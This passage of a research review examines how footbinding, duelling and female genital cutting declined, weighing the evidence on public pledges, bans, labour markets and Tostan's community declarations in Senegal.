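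In the 1905 census, between 75% and 80% of women over about 26 had bound feet. They were already too old for binding when the campaign began, so their rate shows how common the custom was before it. Among girls aged 11 to 15, the rate was 55%, nearly a third lower. Sugar cane, which later drew many women into the fields, covered less than 4% of the farmland in 1905, so it can hardly explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues cautiously credit the campaign. Their finding is the best evidence from any of these studies that persuasion stopped parents from binding their daughters' feet. However, they don't mention the two-sided pledge, so the finding isn't evidence for it, and parents may also have expected a government that disliked the custom to forbid it eventually.

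Women who already had bound feet almost entirely ignored the campaign. Only 0.7% of them had unbound by 1905, but 63% had by 1915. Cheng and colleagues attribute much of this change to the growth of sugar cane farming. Cane needed about 79 days of women's work for a given area, compared with 16 for rice, and the land planted with cane grew ninefold between 1903 and 1918. Across 197 townships, where cane's share of the land had grown by an extra 11 percentage points, the share of women who had unbound was about 8 points higher.

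Farmers who took up cane may have been less attached to tradition. To allow for this, the researchers used the density of narrow-gauge railways that carried nothing but cane, reasoning that these could affect footbinding only by encouraging cane growing. The estimate then rose from 8 points to 19. It fell to about 11 when they counted small townships as heavily as large ones.

The government outlawed binding girls' feet in 1915, the year of the second census. Taiwan Insight's *The Rise and Fall of Chánzú* (2024) gives the same 63% but says these women were forced to unbind after the ban. Cheng and colleagues say that adults could keep their bindings, and they date the unbinding to the decade before. If many women unbound under orders in the months before the census, some of the unbinding that looks like a response to sugar was obedience to the ban, and the cane townships may just have obeyed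 more readily. Liu (2005), writing on women's work under Japanese rule, argues that the government abolished footbinding partly to recruit cheap female labour, which would make the effects of labour and coercion hard to separate even in principle.

Taiwan's records also contain evidence about marriage. Most of the island's Chinese settlers were Hoklo, who bound their daughters' feet, but about 13% of the population were Hakka, who did not. Between 7% and 15% of the Hakka men who married in these years took Hoklo wives. In prefectures where the Hakka made up less than 1% of the population, 78% of Hoklo women had bound feet, compared with 35% where the Hakka made up more than 40%.

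Hakka families with sons resembled families that had promised their sons would not marry women with bound feet, because they offered husbands who did not ask for bound feet. Their presence is the closest thing in the records to a test of that half of the pledge. Cheng and colleagues also report a sharp drop in binding where the Hakka share of a village passed about 6%, which they interpret as a tipping point. But even in the most heavily Hakka areas, a third of Hoklo women had bound feet, while the simple marriage model predicts all or none.

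The Hoklo might also have copied their neighbours. If so, Hakka in the same village should have had more influence than Hakka in the next one. If marriage was the reason, the two effects should have been similar, because the marriage market included both villages. The researchers found no significant difference between them, which gives some support to the marriage explanation. They warn that less traditional Hoklo may have chosen to live near Hakka.

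The historian John Shepherd showed that in Taiwan's 1915 census, Hoklo women who had never had bound feet married at an average age of 20.4, compared with 18.6 for those who had. A 2019 Taipei Times review of his book *Footbinding as Fashion* describes women who were mortified at what unbinding would do to their prestige and their chances of marrying well. So the marriage motive seems better supported in Taiwan than in the inland villages of the mainland. That could be a real difference, or it could reflect the mainland surveys' late date, since they missed anyone who had died by the 1990s.

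### Cities, villages and the state

The societies probably had little direct effect in the inland villages. Gates's respondents did not remember them, and fewer than 4% of the mothers in the later surveys had any education, so hardly any could have read a pamphlet. The societies may still have influenced these villages indirectly, as Mackie says, but nobody has shown that they did, and the surveys did not ask whether a family had known anyone who signed a pledge.

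Government bans did not do much better there. Two thirds of the women surveyed in the eleven provinces had heard of a ban when they were girls, and those women were just as likely to have had bound feet as the rest. What a girl knew is only a rough guide to what her parents knew, but the result is consistent with what women said about enforcement. Governments and warlords sent soldiers or inspectors to levy fines, and women took off their bandages until the officials left, then put them back on. Mackie, citing an earlier historian, says the 1912 ban succeeded in many places. Brown considers the mainland bans largely ineffective but thinks Japanese enforcement ended the custom in Taiwan. If she is right about both, a ban can work when officials enforce it persistently, and the failures of 1665 and 1847 show only that an edict alone isn't enough.

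The pledge societies had most of their members in the cities, where researchers know least about how footbinding ended. It seems to have stopped in the coastal cities in the first two decades of the twentieth century, but no one surveyed it there. By the time researchers began interviewing, few city women who remembered it were still alive. Campaigns, bans and new textile mills arrived in the same places within a few years. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips suggest that the mills mattered more than people have assumed, though they also lack urban data and allow that other causes may have influenced the small educated elite. Even in their rural sample, girls with educated mothers were less likely to have bound feet.

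The remaining evidence for the cities is mostly contemporary description, often by people with a stake in reform. In *Fashioning Progressiveness*, Kwan and Li (2025) trace how Chinese writers since the early twentieth century have portrayed an earlier ban on footbinding, which the Taiping rebels imposed in the mid-nineteenth century. They find that these accounts set progress against backwardness and civilisation against barbarism, in line with the writers' hopes for a modern China. Accounts that credit the natural-foot societies may have the same slant.

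It seems plausible that the pledges helped some urban families stop earlier than they otherwise would have, but doubtful that they explain why the custom ended in the country as a whole. To give a firmer answer for the cities, researchers would need to compare lists of who signed and where they lived with the dates when binding stopped and factory thread arrived in each place. UNICEF's account mentions registers of names, but no one appears to have used them for this.

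## How did duelling end, and what did joint commitments add?

A duel was a formal fight between two gentlemen, under strict rules, to settle an insult. Churches condemned duelling and governments outlawed it, and many of the men who fought agreed with them. These men faced much the same problem as the parents of Chinese girls, because a man who refused a challenge while his peers still accepted them lost their respect. But gentlemen also needed votes and other things from people who did not duel, so opponents outside their class could put pressure on them.

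### Why did men who condemned duelling still fight?

Alexander Hamilton, the first US treasury secretary, opposed duelling on moral grounds, and his eldest son had died in a duel in 1801. In 1804 the vice-president, Aaron Burr, demanded that Hamilton explain a report that he had spoken of Burr in "despicable" terms. Hamilton quibbled over the word, and the two men negotiated for ten days through their seconds, the friends who represented them. According to Library of America (2024), Burr finally tried to force Hamilton to fight, as many insulted gentlemen did, by demanding an impossible apology that covered every insult in their 15-year rivalry.

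They fought in New Jersey on 11 July. Hamilton missed, perhaps on purpose, and died the next day of the wound Burr gave him. According to the Library of Congress (2016), he had written to his wife to explain why he was taking part and why he meant to spare Burr's life. He also left a statement about the duel, which the New-York Historical Society tentatively dates to 10 July. In it he listed his religious objections and his duties to his family and creditors, but wrote that he expected further crises in public life and could be useful in them only if he conformed to the public's prejudice in favour of duelling.

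So Hamilton thought a refusal would not only embarrass him but also end his influence among the people he relied on to get things done. *The dynamics of costly social norms* (Jindani and Young, 2023) uses him as its leading example of a man who followed a custom he opposed because he feared public discredit. Burr was under pressure too, since he had just lost an election for governor of New York and wanted to restore his reputation.

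Duelling may also have served a purpose. Allen and Reed (2006), in *The Duel of Honor*, argue that it tested how much a man had invested in the relationships on which political dealings depended, which people could not observe directly. Suppose that a place in the elite is worth 10 to a man who has spent years building these ties, and 3 to a newcomer who has none. If the danger of a duel is as bad as losing 5, the established man will fight and the newcomer will not. If it is as bad as losing 2, both will fight, and if it is as bad as losing 12, neither will, so the test works only if the rules keep the danger within limits. This could explain why duels followed strict codes and why trivial incidents could set them off, since the quarrel itself hardly mattered.

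Hamilton is an awkward case for this theory. By 1804 he had led an assault in the Revolutionary War and served in George Washington's cabinet, so his peers should not have needed much more evidence about him. But if Allen and Reed are right about duelling in general, duelling was harder to end than a pure convention. If all gentlemen stopped fighting, they would be safer, but patrons would lose a way of deciding whom to trust, and some might want to keep the custom until they had another.

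### What would make it worthwhile to refuse?

Jindani and Young's model sets the harm of following a custom against the social pressure on anyone who departs from it. A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how duelling could end. Suppose accepting challenges does a gentleman 4 units of harm, through the danger to him and his family. Refusing does him 5 units of harm in lost standing if all his peers accept challenges, and proportionately less as more of them refuse. While everyone else accepts, he does better to accept too. Once more than 20% refuse, refusing does less than 4 units of harm, so the rest do better to refuse as well.

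The custom can also collapse without any pledge. If social pressure weakens by a quarter, a gentleman who refuses never loses more than 3.75, and every gentleman gains by refusing whatever the others do. Jindani and Young mention one such explanation, in which industry and the growth of cities made people less dependent on their social ties. They prove that if small departures from the custom attract relatively heavy scorn, weaker pressure either changes nothing or ends the custom completely. Duelling often met that condition, since men normally fought with pistols at ten or twelve paces and one who stood further away looked like a coward. The model therefore fits the sudden end of duelling in Britain, but Jindani and Young do not measure social pressure, so they have not shown that weaker pressure caused it.

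People outside the duelling class can make accepting a challenge more damaging by withholding something from duellists. An honourable excuse, or another way to settle the quarrel, makes refusing less damaging. The table extends the same invented example, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Cost of accepting | Cost of refusing if all others accept | Share who must refuse before the rest gain by refusing |
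|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 20% |
| Voters withhold an office worth 0.5 from duellists | 4.5 | 5 | 10% |
| Voters withhold an office worth 1.5 from duellists | 5.5 | 5 | 0% |
| An honourable excuse cuts the loss of standing by a tenth | 4 | 4.5 | 11% |
| The army dismisses officers who refuse, a further loss of 2 | 4 | 7 | 60% |

If the office is worth more than 1, a gentleman can refuse a duel without waiting for others to do so, because the outsiders have removed the coordination problem. The natural-foot societies had no similar means. Their members had to give up brides with bound feet for their own sons, whereas a voter who rejected a duellist lost only the chance to elect him.

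### The United States

Many states had outlawed duelling by 1804, with little effect on men like Hamilton and Burr. New Yorkers rowed to New Jersey, where officials enforced the ban less strictly. According to Jindani and Young, the party hid the pistols in a bag for the crossing, and the rowers turned their backs so that they could swear they had seen nothing. New Jersey indicted Burr for Hamilton's murder but never tried him, and he returned to Washington to finish his term as vice-president.

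Hamilton's death gave opponents of duelling outside politics an occasion to organise. A meeting in Philadelphia asked clergymen of several denominations to preach against duelling the following Sunday, according to the resolution reproduced in It's Hamiltime's *Eliphalet Nott’s “On the Death of Hamilton” and the Condemnation of Dueling* (2013). PCA Historical Center's *April 16* reports that in 1805 the General Assembly of the Presbyterian Church urged ministers not to attend duellists' funerals. They were also to deny church privileges to anyone who had fought a duel, given or accepted a challenge, or helped to arrange a duel, until he repented.

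Hamilton had met a similar refusal on his deathbed. He asked the Episcopal bishop of New York for communion, and the bishop gave it only after Hamilton had renounced duelling. A church could therefore withhold something that a duellist badly wanted. But Hamilton must have known his church's view before he crossed the river to fight, and it did not stop him.

Lyman Beecher, a Presbyterian minister on Long Island, wanted a penalty that would matter more to ambitious men. In *The remedy for duelling*, a sermon of 16 April 1806, he urged voters to keep duellists out of public office. The PCA Historical Center dates the sermon to 1809, but that is the year of a New York reprint, which also contained the resolutions of the city's Anti-Duelling Association.

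Beecher argued that duelling harmed ordinary citizens as well as the men who fought. A man who stole a shilling in New York, he said, was more certain to be punished than one who killed his neighbour in a duel. He also argued that voters needed to know the private character of candidates, and that few people would publish anything damaging about a man who might challenge them to a duel. If he was right, voters had their own reasons to act and did not have to wait for gentlemen to reform themselves.

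A single voter could follow Beecher's advice without joining anything, but only a large bloc could keep a candidate out of office. Opponents of duelling did meet to make joint commitments. On 3 April 1827, a large assembly gathered in Pittsburgh to adopt resolutions against duelling and heard John Black's *A Sermon on National Righteousness and Sin*. It is unclear how many voters ever made or kept a joint promise.

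A promise not to vote for duellists is not self-enforcing, unlike a pledge to abandon footbinding, because a voter who likes a duellist's policies has a reason to break the promise at every election. Andrew Jackson killed a man in a duel in 1806, and Americans elected him president in 1828 and 1832.

State legislatures could impose the same penalty without relying on voters' resolve. Virginia, for example, passed a law in 1810 that required office-holders to swear that they had not taken part in a duel. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argues in *The Regulation of Social Meaning* (1995) that this kind of law had an advantage over an ordinary ban because it not only penalised duelling but also gave gentlemen an honourable reason to decline. A gentleman who refused to fight for fear of prison seemed to be protecting himself, but one who refused because a duel would bar him from office could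 say that he was honouring what gentlemen considered a duty of their class.

The argument persuasively explains how a gentleman could refuse a duel without disgrace, but it is an interpretation, and southerners went on duelling for another half century. The men who had to enforce these laws often belonged to the class that duelled. Historians commonly connect the end of duelling in the South with the Civil War of 1861–65, which ruined much of that class. In the North, duelling had faded decades earlier. Campaigns by churches and voters may have contributed, but northern gentlemen also seem to have been less attached to duelling in the first place, and no one has separated the two influences.

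### Britain

British law treated killing in a duel as murder, but courts seldom punished gentlemen for it. The Duke of Wellington fought a duel in 1829 while prime minister. In 1841 the House of Lords tried the Earl of Cardigan for wounding another officer and acquitted him on a technicality.

In the early 1840s, opponents of duelling formed an association in London that included peers, members of Parliament, and army and navy officers. Unlike Beecher's voters, these men were likely to be challenged themselves. In principle, membership gave them the kind of excuse Lessig describes, because a man who had publicly promised not to fight could say he was refusing in order to keep his word. The association is the closest parallel to the Chinese pledges in the history of duelling. But a gentleman outside it could still think a member a coward, and there is little evidence of how other gentlemen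 treated members who refused to fight.

The campaign gained strength after Lieutenant Alexander Munro fatally wounded his brother-in-law, Lieutenant-Colonel David Fawcett, in a London duel in July 1843 and the government refused Fawcett's widow a pension. Prince Albert, Queen Victoria's husband, wanted the army to set up courts of honour to settle officers' quarrels. The government instead amended the Articles of War, the army's disciplinary code, in 1844. Under the new articles, it was honourable to apologise for an insult and to accept an apology, and officers who duelled faced dismissal.

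Eighteenth-century versions of the articles had already forbidden challenges and declared that refusing one was no disgrace, but these words alone had not stopped officers from duelling. The 1844 amendment came when opinion was already turning against duelling and officers had just seen a colonel's widow lose her pension. Officers had once risked their place in the regiment if they refused a challenge, but now they risked their commission if they accepted.

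Duelling then disappeared quickly. *Dueling, Conflicting Masculinities, and the Victorian Gentleman* (2017) cites a commentator who, by 1851, classed it with witch-burning as an outmoded practice. The speed is consistent with a tipping point, but the association, the Fawcett scandal and the new articles all came within a few years of one another, so the timing does not show what caused the change.

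The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives less weight to all three in *The Honor Code* (2010). He points out that people had known the moral, religious and legal objections to duelling for centuries, so they cannot explain why it ended when it did. In his account, the aristocracy was losing power, newspapers exposed gentlemen's quarrels to public ridicule, and men of lower rank had begun to duel too, so duelling no longer marked a man as a gentleman. Other historians also credit the rise of a middle class with little sympathy for aristocratic values.

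If Appiah is right, refusing a duel became less damaging because duelling no longer earned the respect that had made men risk their lives for it. The association may have been mostly a sign of that change, though its members might still have helped officers see that their peers had changed their minds, which is what a public declaration is supposed to do. Allen and Reed's theory fits the timing less well, because Britain opened most civil service posts to competitive examination only in 1870, a generation after gentlemen stopped duelling, although patronage had long been shrinking.

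### Germany

German gentlemen fought duels for much longer than British ones did, in large part because of the army. The sociologist Max Weber observed that the state still required its officers to be ready to duel, even though its own criminal code forbade duelling. An officer who refused a challenge could lose his commission. The last row of the table covers this situation, in which an institution withholds a benefit from men who refuse to duel, and a much larger group has to stop together before the rest will follow.

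Courts of honour did not necessarily reduce duelling. For most of the nineteenth century, Prussian officers had such courts, where fellow officers sat as judges. The judges could reconcile two men, but they could also condemn an officer for failing to defend his honour, which left him little choice but to fight. In 1897 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered officers to bring their quarrels to a council of honour before they fought. The order seems to have reduced duelling without ending it.

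Hamilton and Burr also could have settled their quarrel without a duel, if their seconds had agreed on an apology. Negotiation failed because Burr could set terms that Hamilton was bound to refuse, and no third party had the authority to rule those terms unreasonable. A substitute for duelling therefore needs judges with the power to impose a settlement, and the disputants' peers must accept that a man who abides by it has kept his honour. The German courts had authority over officers, but they helped to preserve duelling as long as their judges believed that some insults required a duel.

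In 1902 opponents of duelling founded the German Anti-Duel League, in which Catholic aristocrats were prominent. Its members publicly rejected the duel and campaigned for stronger legal protection against insults and for courts of honour that would settle quarrels peacefully. The league combined a pledge by members of the duelling class with a proposed substitute for the duel. But its members did not control officers' careers, and the army continued to expect officers to fight. Duelling largely ended only after Germany's defeat in 1918, when the imperial officer corps ceased to exist. We cannot tell whether the league would eventually have succeeded without the war.

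## What happened when African villages declared an end to female genital cutting?

The best-known pledges against female genital cutting began in Malicounda Bambara, a village of about 3,000 people in western Senegal. Mackie had predicted in a 1996 article that a pledge association would help end the practice. In 1998 he learned that Malicounda had publicly given it up the summer before, and that the reformers there had never heard of his article.

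According to Mackie, the declarations began with 39 women in a basic education class run by Tostan, a Senegalese organisation. When the class reached women's health, the teacher, whose ethnic group does not practise cutting, brought it up. The women refused to take part and began speaking in their own language, Bambara. After several days they started to compare experiences, and realised that cutting had caused health problems they had blamed on other things. Each had thought she was the only one with these problems because nobody talked about them. A cutter from a nearby village had stopped 30 years earlier, after the operation nearly killed her own daughter.

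The women could choose a village project, and in September 1996 they chose to end cutting. They then had to persuade their husbands, the other women and the village's leaders. The imam ruled that Islam did not require the practice and revealed that he had not had his own daughters cut. On 31 July 1997 the village declared its decision and urged other villages to do the same.

Mackie writes that the villagers reinvented the pledge. Diop, Moreau and Benga (2008), in *Evaluation of the Long-term Impact of the TOSTAN Programme*, report instead that Tostan first suggested a public declaration and the women of Malicounda acted on it. In both accounts, the women themselves decided to oppose cutting. But if the 2008 evaluation is right, Malicounda does not show that a community will come up with a public pledge without outside help.

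### The neighbours' anger and the joint declaration

Some people in nearby villages were furious and sent Malicounda hostile messages. The women were hurt, but they defended their decision and travelled to the villages of Nguerigne Bambara and Keur Simbara to discuss it with women in the Tostan classes there. The women of Nguerigne Bambara renounced cutting on 6 November 1997. Two weeks later, the president of Senegal called on the whole country to follow Malicounda.

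Keur Simbara was much smaller, and its people decided that they could not stop cutting without consulting their relatives in ten villages near the town of Joal. Two men, a teacher in the Tostan programme and a 66-year-old imam who had been a student in it, spent eight weeks going from village to village. At first they were afraid that people would chase them away for raising the subject, but Malicounda's decision gave them a way to begin.

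On 14 and 15 February 1998, each of the ten villages sent its chief and two women to a meeting in Diabougou, where delegations from Malicounda, Nguerigne Bambara and Keur Simbara joined them. The 50 delegates represented 8,000 people in 13 villages. They declared that their communities would stop cutting and promised to spread the decision to others. The ten villages had never had Tostan's classes, and they asked for them in the declaration.

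Keur Simbara is the clearest case of organised diffusion among these pledges. Its people won over their relatives before declaring together with them, whereas Malicounda announced its decision first and argued with its neighbours afterwards. Mackie takes this as evidence for his theory, because Keur Simbara's people knew that any change had to include the families they intermarried with. The inference is reasonable, but people might consult their relatives about any important decision. Malicounda's size may also have mattered, since a village of 3,000 can find more of its spouses at home than a small one can.

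The passages Mackie quotes from the declarations contain no promise about whom sons may marry, though such a promise made up half of the Chinese pledge. The omission matters more if some villages in a marriage circle stay out, because if all of them join, their sons will eventually find only uncut brides there.

Mackie called Malicounda's success unequivocal, citing public opinion in the village and the villagers' statements that they would identify and punish anyone who broke the promise. But he was writing only about two years after the declaration, when most of the girls it was meant to protect were still years from marriage. Nobody could yet know whether they would find husbands as easily as their older sisters had.

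Some people suggested another explanation, that the Bambara, a minority in the area, wanted to be more like the Wolof majority. Mackie replied that the women gave health as their reason, and that neighbouring Bambara who had not heard the health information were hostile. He had a better argument in the case of 18 Fulani villages around Medina Cherif, in the southern region of Kolda, which issued their own joint declaration in June 1998. About 88% of women in their ethnic group there had undergone cutting, and few Wolof lived nearby to imitate.

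### What Tostan teaches and how a village declares

In the late 1990s the programme had six basic modules of 24 two-hour sessions each, or 288 hours, spread over 18 months. They covered problem solving, hygiene, preventing child deaths from diarrhoea and missed vaccinations, managing money, leadership, and working out whether a village project would pay. Participants also learned reading, writing and arithmetic. An additional module covered women's health, and only one session dealt with cutting.

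Mackie thinks this breadth made the message believable. Villagers could test the advice on hygiene or vaccination in their own lives before they heard anything about cutting, whereas outsiders with a single concern arouse suspicion. He also stresses that the teachers never told people what to do. In their interview study, however, Diop and colleagues describe mobilising villages to hold declarations as the programme's ultimate goal. Some villagers said Tostan would accept a village only after it had given up cutting, though this was a marginal view.

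Tostan shortened the programme when expanding it. Diop, Faye and colleagues (2004), in *The TOSTAN Program*, describe a version that reached 90 villages in the Kolda region in 2001. It had four modules, on human rights, problem solving, hygiene and women's health. A facilitator in each village taught about 30 people in their own language, in three two-hour classes a week from January to June. In total, 2,339 women and 221 men took part.

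Tostan also made a routine of what the two men from Keur Simbara had done. It worked with clusters of ten neighbouring villages, and a committee in each village organised meetings with the others to compare experiences and make joint decisions. Participants were to share what they learned with a friend or relative. Tostan expected a small, well-informed group to commit first while others hesitated and a few remained opposed.

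A declaration is a public celebration that villages hold together once their representatives have agreed. At Karcia, in June 2002, representatives of about 300 villages gathered to denounce cutting, and young girls organised a forum against both cutting and early marriage. PBS's *Senegal group finds some success in stopping genital mutilation in African communities* shows a later ceremony in the town of Dialakoto, where communities took turns announcing their decisions in front of elected, traditional and religious leaders. Tostan sees the ceremony as a way to let people renounce the custom without fear of stigma, and as a step in the process rather than its end.

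Communities are still holding declaration ceremonies. Tostan's *In Dakatéli, 27 communities proudly declare abandonment of female genital cutting* (2024) describes a joint declaration in the Kédougou region in May 2024, attended by more than 500 people. Another 27 communities made a declaration in the Coumbacara district of Kolda on 14 June 2026. Tostan's web page *Transforming Stories*, online in August 2026, lists 10,324 communities that have publicly declared an end to cutting and child marriage. This is the organisation's own count, with no breakdown by country, and it includes communities based on their pledges, not on evidence that the practices have stopped.

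### Did cutting fall in the villages that took the classes?

The most detailed evidence comes from the Kolda programme of 2001. Tostan, government staff and a local partner organisation chose its 90 villages. Researchers from the Population Council, a non-profit, picked 20 of them to match the whole group in language, location and size. They compared these with 20 villages of similar size and ethnic make-up that had not had the programme and were far enough away not to hear about it. Villages were not randomly assigned to the programme. Tostan's founder, Molly Melching, co-wrote the 2004 report, so the evaluation was not fully independent.

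The researchers interviewed people in December 2000, before the classes, and in January 2003. They also interviewed people in the programme villages in January 2002, soon after the classes ended. They published the results in a journal article, *The effectiveness of a community-based education program on abandoning female genital mutilation/cutting* (Diop and Askew, 2009). The table uses the figures for women from *Prevalence of Female Genital Cutting Declines in Senegalese Villages Following Educational Program*, Ball's summary of that article.

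| Women who | Programme villages, 2000 | Class members, 2003 | Other women in the same villages, 2003 | Comparison villages, 2000 | Comparison villages, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approved of cutting | 72% | 16% | 28% | 89% | 60% |
| thought it a social necessity | 70% | 15% | 29% | 88% | 61% |
| intended to have daughters cut | 71% | 12% | 23% | 89% | 54% |

Approval of cutting fell by 56 points among class members and by 44 points among their neighbours, so the message evidently spread within the villages. But it also fell by 29 points in the comparison villages, which suggests that something else was changing opinion across the region. Even before the first class, women in the programme villages were less attached to cutting than women in the comparison villages, perhaps because Tostan had worked in Kolda for years and 105 communities there had made a joint declaration in 1999.

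Parents also reported whether their daughters had been cut. Among class members, the share of daughters aged 5 to 10 who were uncut rose from 21% to 49%, and among their neighbours it rose to 44%. There was no such change in the comparison villages. Taken at face value, this is a large effect in two years.

The size of the rise is suspicious, though, because cutting cannot be undone. The girls who were 5 to 10 at the last survey had been roughly 3 to 8 at the first. Most of them were therefore already in the 5-to-10 age group, in which 79% had been cut. The others were 3 or 4, and 68% of girls under 5 were uncut. If there were equal numbers of girls at each age and none were cut between the surveys, about 37% would have been uncut at the end. The assumptions most favourable to the programme raise this to about 44%. These estimates are this report's own, calculated from rounded figures, but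 they suggest that the reported rise is partly due to something other than a change in what families did.

One possibility is that the mothers at the end were not comparable to those at the start, because some women dropped out and others never attended the classes. Another is that some mothers hid what they had done. Senegal had outlawed cutting in January 1999, with up to five years in prison for anyone who performs or orders it, which gave parents in both groups of villages a reason to lie. Parents in the programme villages had another reason, because the Karcia declaration had taken place seven months before the last survey and admitting to a recent cutting meant admitting they had broken a promise.

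The study is also mainly a test of the classes. Only a small proportion of people from the programme villages attended the Karcia ceremony, and the researchers thought the change in attitudes had helped bring about the declaration. They did not compare villages that took the classes and made the declaration with villages that only took the classes.

Religious authority may have mattered as well as marriage. Mandingo villagers seemed more willing to give up cutting than Pulaar ones, and Diop and colleagues suggest in the 2004 report that this was because the Pulaar religious leader did not favour abandoning it. If so, his followers' reference group included someone whose mind a village meeting could not change.

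### Several years after the first declarations

UNICEF commissioned the *Long-Term Evaluation of the Tostan Programme in Senegal* (2008) to study villages in Kolda and the western regions of Thiès and Fatick where Tostan had worked between 1996 and 2000. The evaluation was meant to measure the programme's effect on how many girls were cut, their age at marriage, and the health of mothers and children. One research centre carried out a survey, and the Population Council interviewed villagers for a companion study. The fieldwork took place in 2005–06, according to the Population Council (2008), so most of the villages had made their declarations about six to eight years earlier.

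Tostan cites a later case study for the main result, that cutting had fallen by more than half in the participating villages. This is encouraging because it suggests the change lasted well beyond the ceremony. But the researchers arrived years after the programme, so they could not interview the same families before and after it, as the Kolda study had tried to do. They presumably also relied on parents' word, and by then parents were answering questions about a crime. The law banning cutting came into force midway through the period when these villages made their declarations, so the study could not easily separate the law's effect from that of the promises.

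The choice of villages is another problem. To get the programme, village leaders had to be willing to feed and house a facilitator, draw up a list of participants and build a classroom. Villages that would do all this were probably more open to change than others.

The companion study covered 12 villages and 150 interviews. Ten of the villages had taken the classes and made a declaration, while the other two had only attended a declaration. The researchers had wanted more villages like those two, but nearly all the ones they had in mind had since taken the classes. This suggests that the programme appealed to villages that attended declarations, as it had to the ten villages near Joal, but it also left the researchers almost no way to tell what a declaration does without the classes.

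Some people from villages that only attended a ceremony told interviewers they had heard of festivities in a neighbouring village and sent a few representatives, who learned on arrival that the event was a declaration against cutting. Nobody had spent eight weeks talking to them beforehand. If Tostan's total of 10,324 communities includes villages like these, some of those communities have promised very little.

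According to the people Diop and colleagues interviewed, many of the villages that had taken the classes stopped cutting after their declarations, although some resistance remained. Committees were supposed to check that people kept the promise. In some places the declaration strengthened them at first, but seven years later they no longer existed. The monitoring that Mackie and LeJeune call for had lapsed in the programme most closely associated with their theory. Diop and colleagues recommended more support for villages after a declaration and for families that had given up the practice.

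### Did the ban help the declarations or hide the cutting?

Delegations from the first declaring villages took part in the parliamentary discussions before the 1999 law. Mackie thought the law provoked some people to defiance but gave others an extra argument for stopping. He advised against enforcing it harshly.

Tostan's *Abandoning Female Genital Cutting* describes the effects of harsh enforcement in Thiarap, a village in Kolda. A few years after the law passed, police took the village's elders away for questioning about a cutting ceremony. Seven people, including the chief, were sentenced to four months and ten days in prison. The chief says that nobody explained to them why the practice was harmful, and families in such remote villages kept cutting in secret. Thiarap joined Tostan's programme in 2024 and was one of the 27 communities that declared an end to cutting in June 2026. Tostan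 promotes education as an alternative to policing, so its account naturally favours that approach, but one would also expect a law without local support to drive the practice into hiding.

Secrecy makes declarations harder to evaluate. From 2008 to 2012, UNICEF and the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) ran a joint programme against cutting in several countries, inspired by Tostan's method. UNFPA and UNICEF's *UNFPA-UNICEF Joint Programme on Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting*, an evaluation of the programme's work in Senegal, credited it with helping declarations to spread. The evaluation also warned that cutting was becoming more secretive, that promises were poorly monitored, and that relying almost exclusively on Tostan's approach had left no room to test alternatives. Even so, it said the growing number of declarations suggested that Senegal could soon be free of the practice.

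### A 2026 evaluation with no clean comparison

More than a decade later, it was still hard to measure the effect of any campaign against cutting in Senegal, which had by then had 25 years of them. The Girl Generation, a programme that the UK government funded in Ethiopia, Kenya, Senegal and Somaliland from 2022 to 2025, shows this difficulty. It relied on community and couples' dialogues, youth clubs, religious leaders and grants to local groups, so it is not a test of declarations.

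The African Population and Health Research Center (APHRC), which evaluated the Senegalese part, had planned to compare programme areas with other areas before and after. But by the first survey in early 2023, activities had already begun in some places, and other organisations were campaigning in the comparison areas. In the Kédougou and Tambacounda regions, 34% of people in programme areas and 19% in comparison areas had come across activities against cutting. The researchers therefore compared people who reported contact with any such activity with people who did not (APHRC, *The Girl Generation*, 2026). This comparison can reveal associations but cannot establish whether the activities caused any change.

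In Kolda and neighbouring Sédhiou, people in programme areas who reported contact with the programme were about 12 times as likely to know a lot about cutting, 59% less likely to intend it for their daughters, and about 3.7 times as likely to have encouraged someone else to give it up. But they were also about 3.7 times as likely to favour discrimination against uncut girls, and much less likely to oppose social penalties for families who stopped. In Kédougou and Tambacounda, people who reported contact knew more about cutting and held stronger beliefs against it, but there was no clear link between contact and what they intended for their daughters.

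APHRC suggests that the results in Kolda and Sédhiou were unfavourable because activities were concentrated in the more conservative communities. This is plausible, but the kind of people who attended could also explain the good results. The researchers measured knowledge, attitudes and intentions, and did not report whether fewer girls were cut.

One result from Somaliland, where nearly all women have undergone cutting, is closer to Mackie's theory. 62% of respondents there said they completely opposed the practice, but they perceived less opposition among their families and communities. That looks like pluralistic ignorance, which a public declaration is well suited to correct. However, some of the gap could come from politeness, because people may tell an interviewer what they think the interviewer wants to hear about their own views and be franker about their neighbours'.

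### How much of Senegal's decline can declarations explain?

In the 2005 national survey, about 28% of women in Senegal had undergone cutting. The figure was 26% in 2010–11, according to Africa Check's *13,9 % des jeunes filles sont-elles excisées au Sénégal ?* (2018). A ministry official quoted in SenePlus' *Baisse de la prévalence des mutilations génitales féminines au Sénégal* put it at 25% in 2019 and 20.1% in 2023 for women aged 15 to 49.

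The latest drop is too steep to be entirely real. Cutting is permanent, so apart from deaths and migration, the national figure can fall only as girls turn 15 and enter the survey and older women pass 49 and leave it. Over four years, that replaces little more than a tenth of the women surveyed. Even if none of the newcomers had been cut, the figure would have fallen by only three or four points, not the reported five. The rest must come from differences between the samples or from women being less willing to say they had been cut.

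A large part of the 20.1% are also women who were too old for a declaration to protect. Girls in Senegal are typically cut at around the age of four, and most women who were 30 or older in 2023 had passed that age before Malicounda's declaration. Any protection from a declaration would show up only among younger women, and only in places where people cut girls. The share of women who have been cut ranges from over 90% in Kédougou to less than 1% in Diourbel, according to the statistical profile *Mutilations génitales féminines au Sénégal*.

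The law, schooling, migration to towns and other campaigns may all have affected those younger women, and approval fell sharply even in Kolda villages without Tostan's classes. Declarations probably contributed in some villages, but none of these studies shows how much of the national decline is due to them. To estimate that, researchers would have to track girls in declaring villages and in similar villages that did not declare, and confirm cutting without relying on parents' reports. They would also have to account for the declaring villages' willingness to declare, which is why a randomised trial, such as the one researchers later ran in Somalia, is more informative than another count of declarations.

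## Do public declarations work when they are tested?

Outside Senegal, researchers have tested the case for declarations more directly. In Sudan, they checked the premise behind declarations, that families cut their daughters because the families around them do. In Somalia, they used a computer to choose which communities would hold public declarations and which would not.

### Mixed villages in Sudan

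Under the marriage model, a group of intermarrying families should end up with either all of them cutting or none. Efferson and colleagues (*Science*, 2015) looked for this pattern in 45 communities in the state of Gezira. They did not trust what parents tell interviewers about cutting, so they checked girls' feet for henna. Families in Gezira put henna on a young girl's feet only when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for several weeks. Cutting usually takes place in the summer before a girl starts school at six, or earlier.

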